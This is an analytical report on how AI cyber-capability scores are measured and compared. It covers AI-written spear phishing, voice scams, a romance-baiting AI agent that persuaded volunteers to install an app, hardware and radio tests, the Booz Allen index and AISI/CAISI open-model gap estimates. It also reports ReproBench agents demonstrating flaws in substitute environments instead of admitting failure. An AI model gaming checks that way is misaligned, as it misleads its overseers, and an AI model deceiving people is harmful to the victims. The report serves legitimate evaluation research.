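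Anthropic says 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, but the review covered about a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic sends the ones that look most serious for review first, so the figure may not hold for the rest. It also includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. Poireault reports a much worse result from curl, whose lead maintainer assessed Anthropic reports in November. Of the 25 with a verdict, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic's newer scanning service leaves the checking to maintainers, which may explain much of the difference.

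Severity ratings show a similar gap. In April, outside experts agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By November, according to VulnCheck figures quoted by Cornelißen, Claude had rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The two sets of ratings may not cover the same flaws, but the gap is a reason to doubt that judging severity better is one of the model's main advantages.

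Both companies have an interest in how people read these numbers, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. The count of fixes is better suited to judging Glasswing itself, because the programme was meant to give defenders a head start. An unfixed flaw doesn't give them one, however skilfully the model found it.

### Evidence before the harm

A good objection to requiring evidence from real attacks is that a warning score is supposed to prompt action before an attack, so a company that waited for victims before trusting it would act too late. Acting on the score also changes the outcome. Anthropic withheld the model because its test results looked dangerous, so an absence of attacks using it might mean that the results were misleading or that the restriction worked.

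This is a reason not to require past harm before imposing temporary restrictions, but testers should still look for outcomes that appear sooner.

A trial with human testers would be the most direct test. Researchers could randomly assign security professionals or novices to work with or without the model, give everyone the same authorised target, and compare how many break in and how long they take. If 20% would succeed without the model and 50% with it, about 40 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's account of its untrained engineers suggests that the effect could be large, but its size can't be estimated without a comparison group.

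To compare how well an old and a new model discover flaws, researchers could give both the same budget and code, and have experts judge the findings without knowing which model produced them. The equal budget would remove the spending problem that left Epoch AI unsure. They would need code whose flaws neither model could have read about in training.

Tests on working systems, with the owners' permission, would be even closer to real attacks. AISI said in April that it would track how AI-assisted vulnerability searches and penetration tests perform on real systems.

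Decoy computers can provide early evidence about actual attackers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes vulnerable copies of a medical records system that VulnCheck set up as decoys in seven countries in November. Attackers were exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers, and the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. None of the five flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws, so anyone relying on that list would have missed the attacks. But the attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, and decoys rarely reveal whether an attacker used AI.

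When a company imposes a restriction based on a score, it could also write down what it expects the score to predict. It might forecast, for instance, that the median time to exploitation will fall below 60 days within six months of similar models becoming widely available. If the median then stayed at 80 days, the company would have evidence against its interpretation of the score and a reason to revise the threshold before using it on the next model.

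## Social engineering, hardware and radio attacks

The cyber scores used in most release decisions come from tests of attacks on software and networks. Attacks on hardware, radio links and people rarely affect those scores, although researchers have begun to test models on all three.

### What the public suites cover

Siddik (2026) compares the best-known test suites in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* and warns that they "do not estimate real-world autonomous cyber risk". The suites include NYU CTF Bench, which has about 200 puzzles from one long-running competition, and CyberSecEval, a series of tests from Meta. The third version of CyberSecEval includes a phishing test in which a second AI model plays the victim.

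| Suite | Software | Networks | Hardware | Radio | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| NYU CTF Bench | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| CVE-Bench | Web applications only | No | No | No | No |
| ExploitGym | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| CyberSecEval 3 | Yes | Partly | No | No | Simulated victims only |
| CAIBench | Yes | Yes | Partly (robot puzzles) | No | No |

"Networks" here means moving through a network of several machines, as a cyber range requires. None of the six public suites tests radio attacks or measures whether a model can deceive a real person. Private tests are a little broader. Irregular's FrontierCyber includes phones and routers, and some of its simulated networks have simulated employees.

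### Phishing by email

Phishing uses a deceptive message to get someone to click a link or reveal information, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. An early trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), divided 101 people into four groups. Ordinary phishing emails had a click rate of 12%. Tailored emails had click rates of 54% when human experts wrote them, 54% when an AI system did all the work, and 56% when a person helped the AI. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), also reports that the system's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases.

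If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, so a rate of 54% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The AI clearly beat the ordinary emails, but although it tied with human experts, their true rates could differ greatly in either direction.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a much larger trial, found such a difference. The researchers sent one email to each of 7,741 employees at a university. Small open models, running on the researchers' own hardware, looked up 3,310 of the employees online and wrote each a personalized email. A senior researcher did the same for another 100, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, one written by a person and the other by an AI model.

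The researchers concluded that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but they could personalise emails only for people with public information online, and most generic emails went to people without any. About 600 people with public information also received a generic email, which allows a fairer comparison. The last column of the table below averages the published rates for people with little, some and a lot of public information.

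| Email | Click rate, everyone who received it | Click rate, only people with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | 4.9% |

(The published figure for AI personalisation is 10.0%, because it is a share of emails sent. The others are shares of emails delivered.)

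Among comparable people, AI personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.5 to 2. The effect is still substantial, but part of the apparent tripling came from differences in who received the emails, which is construct-irrelevant variance. The university had also warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered click rates, and had set its spam filter to let the emails through, which raised them.

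The human-written emails got clicks at more than twice the rate of the AI emails, but one researcher wrote them all, so the result compares these particular models with one skilled person. The AI emails were far cheaper, at about three cents each or roughly 30 cents per click, while the researcher spent nearly half an hour per click. A score based on click rates would therefore rank the researcher as the greater threat, even though a criminal with thousands of targets would choose the AI.

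An email's topic can affect its click rate as much as who or what wrote it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment on 7,225 students in which 37.3% of recipients clicked on a message about course registration, compared with 13.3% across all the messages. The click rate also depends on whether it is calculated per person or per email. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people clicked, which is 11% of the people but 4.5% of the emails.

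Heiding and Lermen also counted clicks by model. Emails from Meta's models got 8 of the 12 clicks, and the 33 from OpenAI's models got none. But at the average click rate of 4.5%, 33 emails would get no clicks about 22% of the time, so the trial can't rank the models.

### Voice calls and long conversations

Many deceptions need more than one email. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of one of five scam calls and asked whether they would do what the caller wanted. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might, rising to 36% for a call that imitated a relative in distress.

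Nobody in this study received an actual call, and the percentages include people who were unsure. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) also measured stated intentions rather than behavior. Its participants rated AI-written spear-phishing emails and said they would open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 responses, far above the click rate in Czybik and colleagues' field trial. The two studies used different emails and participants, but the gap is a reason not to treat stated intentions as clicks.

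Another possible measure is whether people can tell that a caller is an AI. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) found that its 22 participants could not do this reliably. This measure is probably a poor substitute for measuring deception, because in the larger voice study the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not the listener thought the voice was human. The larger study also estimated that human scam callers would lose money at US wages, while some AI voices would roughly break even or make a small profit, so here too the main change may be in the cost of an attack.

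*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) provides the best evidence on long deceptions. It studies romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend victims for weeks before persuading them to invest in a fraud. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

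Those percentages correspond to 10 people who obeyed the AI and 4 who obeyed the human. Every volunteer had both partners, so the strength of the result depends on how many people obeyed both. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. If nobody obeyed both, it would do so about 18% of the time. The partners also recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals. However, the volunteers reported significantly more trust in the AI, which makes a real difference more plausible.

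Gressel and colleagues also have evidence from actual crime, which few cyber tests offer. They interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them trafficking victims. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 interviewees about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate and polish messages. In one operation the researchers mapped, 87% of the staff did the scripted chatting that an AI could take over. But insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for AI, and that senior staff always handled the final request for money.

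### Why deception rarely enters a cyber score

Social engineering tests are harder to repeat than puzzles, and they can harm the people who take part. Gressel and colleagues needed an ethics board's permission to deceive their volunteers, whom they screened for distress, monitored throughout and debriefed afterwards. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured how suspicious its phishing emails seemed instead of sending them to their intended targets, because a direct test "raises substantial ethical concerns".

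Comparing models also requires many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 10% to 13%, a tester would need about 1,800 recipients for each model. Testers can't reuse those people for the next model, because anyone who has been caught once is likely to be more careful. A company that releases a new model every few months would struggle to run such trials before each release.

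Simulated victims would solve these problems only if models that fool them also fool real people, and testers would need human trials to find out. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) argues that no existing framework reproducibly models the whole path from an attacker's abilities to a victim's decision. A reasonable compromise would be to run a cheap simulation on every model and occasionally check the simulation against a large human trial.

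Company frameworks differ on whether a cyber rating should cover deception. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion as a category separate from cyber, and the 2025 version dropped it. The criteria for High and Critical cyber capability don't mention deceiving people. Meta's 2025 framework for its most advanced models defines cyber risk more broadly, and its cyber outcomes include widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. But none of the four tests on which Meta compared Code World Model with similar models involved deceiving anyone, so those results are no better as evidence about deception.

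### Chips and connected devices

Most hardware tests for AI models use the code that describes a chip's circuits before the chip is made, so a model can look for flaws without touching any equipment. *AttackonCTF* (2026), which is about protecting hardware-hacking contests from AI, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 50 flaws in 26 chip components, collected from three competitions held in 2025. *SecRTL-Bench* (2026) uses real designs and gives separate scores for detecting, locating and repairing flaws. Current models are much better at diagnosing flaws than at repairing them, so a combined score would overstate their value to a chip maker that needs repairs.

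The set-up can change these scores more than the choice of model does. In *SV-LLM* (2025), models had to write test programs that triggered known flaws in chip designs.

| Model | Simple prompt | With agent software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 87% |
| o1 | 20% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 43% | 89% |

o3-mini was far ahead when the models were given a simple prompt, but when software guided them through repeated attempts, all three models scored within seven points of one another and o1 fell from second place to last. These models are old, but poor tools could lower newer models' hardware scores too.

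Testing finished devices is harder. Connected devices such as routers run on firmware, which is software built into the hardware, and a tester who doesn't have the device has to imitate one on an ordinary computer. In *ReproBench* (2026), agents received only the catalogue number of a known firmware flaw and had to recreate the device's software environment and demonstrate the flaw there. When this became difficult, the agents demonstrated the flaw in a substitute environment instead of reporting failure. A scoring program that checked only whether the flaw appeared would count this as success, even though the agent had shown nothing about the real device.

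Using real devices would avoid this problem but make testing slower. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes researchers who used agents to search firmware for flaws. One agent asked its human partner to buy devices so it could check its findings, and also needed someone to handle Bluetooth equipment. The agents could not reliably identify real flaws without people who insisted on proper checks.

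Physical attacks, such as reading a secret key from the power a chip uses, are almost absent from these tests. *CESBench* (2026), a test about cryptography in connected devices, notes that earlier hardware benchmarks include physical attacks only as weaknesses in code or as requests that a model should refuse. Whether a model refuses such a request doesn't show whether it could carry out the attack.

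Research shows that AI can help with hardware security, and *Mjolnir* (2026) extends this work to the chips and firmware that other parts of a computer rely on for their security. But results on chip code are closer to software scores than the word "hardware" suggests, and they can't show whether a model could guide someone through an attack with laboratory instruments.

### Radio

Tests of radio attacks are even rarer. The most relevant is *5UGUE* (Hua, Udeshi and colleagues, October 2026), a study of an AI agent built for fuzzing 5G phones, which means sending them many malformed messages to see which ones make them fail. The agent used real radio equipment to test five commercial phones, and it was run with six AI models.

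The agent's best runs caused 167 crashes in total, compared with 13 for an earlier automated tool. Many were repeats, and counting only unique crashes lowers the totals to 31 and 6, which reduces the agent's advantage from about thirteenfold to about fivefold. Across all the experiments, Hua and colleagues identified 46 unique crashes. The manufacturers confirmed that other researchers had already reported 44 of these problems. The other two were new, and the chip maker MediaTek rated both as high severity.

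The study shows that a language model can find real flaws over a radio link, which no CTF score could have established. The flaws allow denial-of-service attacks, which disable a device without giving the attacker control, so the study doesn't show that a model could take over a phone. It also tested a whole system, since adding tools to the agent improved its results and people had already set up the radio equipment. When the researchers adapted the agent to Bluetooth, it found an average of 1.6 unique crashes.

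Other work shows that AI can operate radios, but this work doesn't test attacks. In *RadioMaster* (2026), an AI system configured radio transmissions up to 28 times faster than experts working alone and up to 7 times faster than experts with an AI coding assistant. Security researchers could benefit from making the same comparison with and without AI. *CAI Fluency* (2025) lists ready-made AI agents for testing Wi-Fi and low-frequency radio devices but gives no scores for them.

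A proper radio test would need several real devices, a shielded room to keep signals from interfering with other people's equipment, and a way to reset every device to the same state after each attempt. Testers would have to repeat each task, because reception varies, and give credit for stages between receiving a signal and controlling a device. They would also need a human or an older tool for comparison. *RemoteRF* (2026) describes some of the necessary infrastructure, a shared laboratory where AI agents can reserve and operate real radios over the internet, with automatic lockouts that prevent unsafe or illegal transmissions. It was built for research and teaching, but a similar laboratory could let several testers run the same radio tasks on many models.

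### How much the omissions matter

The omissions are arguably harmless because software attacks dominate the harms that companies fear most. A software exploit can reach millions of machines from anywhere, whereas a radio attack usually requires a transmitter near the victim. The danger from AI is also clearest in software attacks. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on software flaws, concludes that AI agents, including some built on freely downloadable models, can find and confirm flaws at an expert level without human help.

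Records of real breaches partly support this argument. In Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, attackers got in by misusing login details in 22% of cases, by exploiting software flaws in 20% and by phishing in 16%. The phishing figure probably understates the role of deception, because attackers may have obtained some of the login details by deceiving someone earlier. The rapid rise in exploited flaws during 2026 may have shifted the balance towards software since then.

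The security company Barracuda Networks, as quoted by Czybik and colleagues, links spear phishing to 66% of breaches, although such emails make up only 0.1% of phishing emails. Barracuda sells email protection, and a breach "linked" to spear phishing didn't necessarily start with it. The large gap between the two companies' figures shows how much such estimates depend on definitions. Neither company's figures justify leaving deception out of an estimate of breach risk.

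The opposing argument is that a low score can falsely reassure people about a model that is good at deception. The phishing results support this. GPT-4o did poorly on Cybench, yet it was part of the agent that outperformed human partners in the romance-baiting study. Small open models, which generally do poorly on hard CTFs, generated the university emails. So a regulator who cleared a model because it failed hacking puzzles would have learned almost nothing about its use in fraud. According to FBI figures quoted by Heiding and Lermen, Americans aged 60 and over lost nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. That is far below the catastrophic losses OpenAI's framework covers, but it is a large harm that requires no exploit.

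A good counterargument is that restricting a stronger model may prevent little additional harm if weak models can already deceive people cheaply. A small increase in click rates may not matter to a company under attack. Suppose an attacker emails 50 employees, and each decides independently whether to click. At a click rate of 4%, the chance that at least one clicks is 87%. At 10%, it is over 99%. The company's defenses after a click, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, then matter more than which model wrote the email.

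But this reply assumes that stronger models are not much better at deception, and no one has tested that at scale. The AI emails at the university were less than half as successful as a person's, so there was room for improvement. Stronger models could also combine deception with skills that weaker ones lack. The simulated networks that models took over in the UK AI Security Institute's tests all gave the attacker a foothold, which a successful deception can provide. A model that can both deceive an employee and take over the network would need much less human help than either score alone suggests.

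There is therefore a fairly good case that omitting radio and physical attacks is harmless, because they are hard to carry out on a large scale, but the lack of tests leaves this mostly unproven, and the case for omitting deception is weak. A company or regulator that uses a low score as reassurance should report deception, hardware and radio as "not tested" beside it, so that readers don't mistake missing evidence for low risk.

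## Indexes and gap estimates that compare American and Chinese models

Governments and their contractors also use cyber scores to compare countries. In 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ranked American and Chinese models on a single index, and the British and American governments jointly tested a new Chinese model. AISI estimated how many months open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed ones. Such comparisons require decisions about how much each test counts and how to convert a difference in scores into months.

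### Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks nine American and nine Chinese models by the Cyber Weapon Index (CWI), the average of two scores. The Vulnerability Research Score (VRS) measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled programs without the source code. The targets are a small program with a planted flaw and a large software library with a real one. The Kill Chain Attainment Score (KCAS) measures how far a model gets through a seven-stage attack on a Windows network, from reconnaissance to full administrator control. Each model attempts the attack both with and without a stolen login.

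Booz Allen repeated each test and scored the models from the network's logs, so a model got no credit for falsely claiming success. But it published no margins of error and didn't explain how it weights the two programs within VRS or the seven stages within KCAS. Those weights affect how models compare. Claude Opus 4.8 got no further than the fourth stage and scored 50 on KCAS, while Kimi K3 reached the sixth stage and scored 38, presumably because it reached its furthest stage less reliably.

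The harder half of VRS also depends on a single real flaw. Booz Allen wrote that all nine frontier models it tested through their makers' online services scored zero on that flaw. It also wrote that Anthropic's frontier models identified the flaw and that Claude Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* points out that the report never reconciles these statements. Even if it did, one flaw is very little evidence of how well a model finds flaws in general.

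### Changing the weights

Because Booz Allen published both scores for every model, anyone can recompute the ranking with different weights. The last two columns below show the recomputed rankings for the top ten. The other eight models all scored zero on VRS.

| Model | Country | VRS | KCAS | CWI | Rank if VRS counts for 75% | Rank if KCAS counts for 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | US | 74 | 86 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
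| Grok-4.5 | US | 43 | 55 | 49 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 39 | 53 | 46 | 3 | 3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | US | 20 | 56 | 38 | 7= | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 38 | 38 | 38 | 4 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 27 | 47 | 37 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 22 | 50 | 36 | 7= | 5 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | US | 23 | 45 | 34 | 9 | 7 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | US | 29 | 36 | 33 | 6 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | China | 13 | 34 | 23 | 10 | 10 |

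Claude Mythos has the highest score on both tests, so it comes first under any weighting. Grok-4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol keep their places unless KCAS counts for more than about 86% of the total. The order below them depends heavily on the weights. If KCAS counted for 58% instead of 50%, Kimi K3 would fall from a tie for fourth to seventh.

VRS and KCAS have a correlation of 0.87 across all 18 models, as would be expected if the index measured one ability, but the correlation is almost exactly zero among the models ranked second to ninth. Part of the drop is an artefact, because selecting models with similar totals lowers the correlation. Even so, the two scores disagree most among models with the closest totals.

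The index also exaggerates the gap between the two countries' best results. The top American score is 36 points above the top Chinese score on VRS and 39 points above it on KCAS, but 42 points above it on the combined index. The combined gap is larger because Claude Mythos leads on both tests, while the best Chinese model is Kimi K3 on one and GLM-5.2 on the other, and an attacker could use both.

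The American models average 38 on the CWI and the Chinese models 19, although Booz Allen wrote that it found "no substantial differentiation" between the two groups. Neither average is a good estimate of its country's ability, because each depends on how many weaker models the testers included.

### The addendum and later updates

Booz Allen published the index on 2 September, one day after OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold. The index did not include Astra. A week later, the firm reissued *The Offensive Frontier* with an addendum that replaced some of the rankings. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, interprets the new charts as showing that Astra was the second model, after Claude Mythos, to complete the network attack reliably, and that three others, including GLM-5.2, completed it occasionally.

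By 28 October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, and Claude Opus 5 ranked first. Only one Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was in the top ten, down from three in the original September report. But the gap between the best Chinese and American scores had narrowed, because the highest Chinese KCAS had risen from 47 to 70 while the highest American KCAS was still 86.

Saturation could explain part of that gain. Claude Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt, yet the highest American score did not rise above 86. If 86 is close to the highest score a model can get in practice, KCAS can't show any further American improvement.

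A ranking of current models should change when better ones appear, so the new entries are not evidence that the index is a poor measure. But they do limit how long anyone can rely on it. For example, the finding that only one model could reliably complete the attack was out of date within a week.

A better check of stability is whether a model keeps its position when the test conditions change. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18, with a CWI of 13, but it rivalled Claude Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness, software that supplies tools and memory and keeps a model on task. The firm left harnesses out of the main test to isolate what each model could do alone. That is a reasonable construct, but the firm's policy advice depends on a different one, since Booz Allen argues in the same report that the real unit of risk is the whole system. It did not test how much a harness would help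 the Chinese models.

Refusals also affect the comparison. OpenAI's general model refused a task that required stealth, while a version tuned for cyber work carried it out. By October, every leading American provider in the index restricted attacks in some way, and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused them because Booz Allen had no privileged access. GLM-5.3-Flash runs on a user's own computer without any provider's controls. A low American score may therefore reflect access rather than ability. Such scores are useful for judging what an ordinary criminal could do with each model, but misleading for comparing the two countries' technical progress.

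Refusals might also help explain why the models ranked differently on another network test. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. On KCAS, Claude Mythos beat Sol by 33 points.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in how readers respond. It sells cyber security services, and it launched Vellox Labs Guile, a product for disrupting AI attackers, when it announced the index (Booz Allen, 2026). The report calls for binding deadlines for operators of critical infrastructure to show that they can withstand AI attacks, and for a national programme to test American and foreign models.

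The case for deadlines depends on the absolute claim that AI models can take over real networks, and hardly on the ranking. The index's evidence for this claim comes from one test network. Sanabria thinks the Windows design is a fair choice because it resembles the networks of many companies that attackers break into, but he objects that Booz Allen published no costs. He also assumed that nobody was trying to stop the attacks. Booz Allen calls the network "defended" and describes sensors that detect intrusions, but describes no staff who respond to them.

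### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested the model on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards exploiting 41 known browser flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

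| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws used to run the model's own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete solutions | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The agencies drew 95% confidence intervals on their ExploitBench charts but did not print the numbers. The counts give a rough idea of the uncertainty. If each attempt was independent, Kimi K3's 0 of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, and its 1 of 10 with a rate from under 1% to about 45%. Even so, two equally good models would show a difference as large as 1 of 10 versus 7 of 10 only about 2% of the time.

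Intervals of this kind may not cover differences in the test set-up. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, reports a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9. Two weeks later, the joint assessment gave the same model 24.4%, a difference of more than three standard errors. A three-point shift matters for Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2, but it matters little for the 44-point gap to the American models.

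UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 was significantly below the leading models and above GLM-5.2. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access. They called the results preliminary because Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. They did not estimate the gap in months or recommend any policy.

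They also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of overall cyber capability, but this placement is weaker evidence. The chart uses a Rasch model, rescaled so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of a set of equally hard tasks would solve 91% of them if it scored 400 points higher. The other models' positions come from tasks covering several cyber skills, but Kimi K3's comes from ExploitBench alone. The agencies gave Kimi K3 a wider interval for that reason, but the interval can't show how it would do at skills they didn't test.

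CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 shows how much a single benchmark can change the estimated gap between two models. Claude Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench by 57.2% to 40.7%, but GPT-5.5 was ahead on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 capture-the-flag tasks, by 70.5% to 65.6%. If all the tasks within each benchmark were equally hard, Mythos Preview would be about 116 points ahead on ExploitBench and 39 behind on CTF-Archive. The CTF-Archive difference could be due to chance, but ExploitBench alone would suggest a much larger lead for Mythos Preview than the two benchmarks together.

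### From scores to months

To convert scores into months, AISI finds a leading closed model that performed about as well as the open model and counts the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. An alternative is to fit a line to the scores of the leading closed models over time and find the date at which the line reaches the open model's score.

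Neither method gives one answer for a model, because the answer depends on the test.

| Open model | Tester | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined cyber benchmarks | About 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined benchmarks in all subjects | About 6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 5 |
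| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI | Combined benchmarks in five subjects | About 8 |

In the table, CAISI's gaps for GLM-5.2 are the time since the release of the closed model CAISI considered similar. Its estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro comes from a separate CAISI report. The "more than 7" follows from AISI's finding that DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was already behind the leading models then. DeepSeek's result on that test therefore falls outside AISI's headline range.

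AISI treats results on the simulated network as weaker evidence than results on the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. But someone worried about autonomous intrusions has good reason to pay more attention to the longer gap on the simulated network. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* assesses a later model, GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's cyber index, which consists mostly of exploitation tests.

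The same matching method gives a rough gap estimate for Kimi K3. The model averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, just above the 16 that AISI reported for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier. Kimi K3 also completed the network once, which Opus 4.6 did not do in ten attempts.

A gap measured in months also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Suppose the best closed model can complete tasks twice as long as the best open model can. If that length doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated in November 2025, the open model is eight months behind. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, the same difference in ability is a gap of 4.7 months. AISI found that the later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

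Faster progress can therefore shorten the gap in months without the open models catching up in ability. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reported AISI's result under a headline that the gap "is shrinking". At the slower pace, a gap of 6 to 10 months is 0.75 to 1.25 doublings of task length. At the faster pace, 4 to 7 months is about 0.85 to 1.5 doublings, so the gap in ability might not have shrunk. However, if the faster pace already applied in 2025 and AISI had underestimated it, the gap then was 1.3 to 2.1 doublings and has since narrowed.

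Defenders still have a good reason to express the gap in months, because they need to know how long they have to prepare. But AISI's method measures how long ago closed models were as good as today's open models, which doesn't show when open models will match today's closed ones. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat them.

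Comparing models at the same token budget also leaves out differences in cost. A 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek. The extra attempts would narrow the practical gap only on tasks that DeepSeek sometimes solves.

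### How saturation can shrink the gap

Suppose an open model's odds of solving any task are a tenth of a closed model's. On a hard test where the closed model solves 50% of the tasks, the open model would solve about 9%. On an easy test where the closed model solves 99%, the open model would solve about 91%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 41 percentage points on the hard test and only 8 on the easy one.

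Saturation can also affect estimates of the gap in months. For example, closed models released in February, April and June might have abilities of 100, 140 and 180, and an open model released in June might have an ability of 110. A test that can't measure anything above 100 would give all four the maximum score, so the open model would appear level with the newest closed one. A harder test would place it a quarter of the way from the February model to the April one, about three and a half months behind the newest closed model. A tester using the easy test could instead match the open model to the first closed model with the maximum score and estimate a gap of four months, but couldn't tell whether the open model was better than the February one.

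AISI's short tasks could be vulnerable to this, because 43 of the 70 are at the two easier levels and only eight are at the expert level. AISI partly checked for it by running its full set of 96 tasks with a budget of 50 million tokens, and the open models still matched the same closed models. The Last Ones also leaves little room for higher scores, since the leading American models average 28.5 of its 32 steps. An open model that completed nearly every step would therefore appear as capable as the leading models. However, AISI's harder Zero Energy network still clearly separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol.

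### What the comparisons have been used for

AISI uses its estimate to argue that defenders have little time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The estimate doesn't have to be precise for this purpose, because defenders would need to start now whether the gap is four months or seven. A government setting a deadline would need to be more careful, and it would be safer to use the shortest credible gap.

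US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the Kimi K3 assessment as showing that the model was behind America's leading models, which the evidence supports. The Decoder argued that the results also fit an accusation by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's outputs might do well on general tests and poorly on cyber ones. The results are consistent with that explanation, but they could also occur if Moonshot had put less effort into cyber training.

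Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to chips covered by US export controls. Neither agency's assessment recommends changing those controls. A gap in months couldn't show whether the controls work, because a government would also need to estimate how large the gap would have been without them.

### When a relative comparison is enough

As with Meta's comparison of open models, the usual defence of such rankings is that a flawed test can still put models in the right order. If a score is a model's ability plus some distortion from the test, the difference between models A and B is

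score<sub>A</sub> − score<sub>B</sub> = (ability<sub>A</sub> − ability<sub>B</sub>) + (distortion<sub>A</sub> − distortion<sub>B</sub>)

The distortions cancel out if they affect both models equally, as they might when no model faces defenders. They do not cancel out when one model is affected more than the other, for example because only one refuses to attack, benefits from a harness, or has seen the answers in training. They also do not cancel out when both models score near the maximum.

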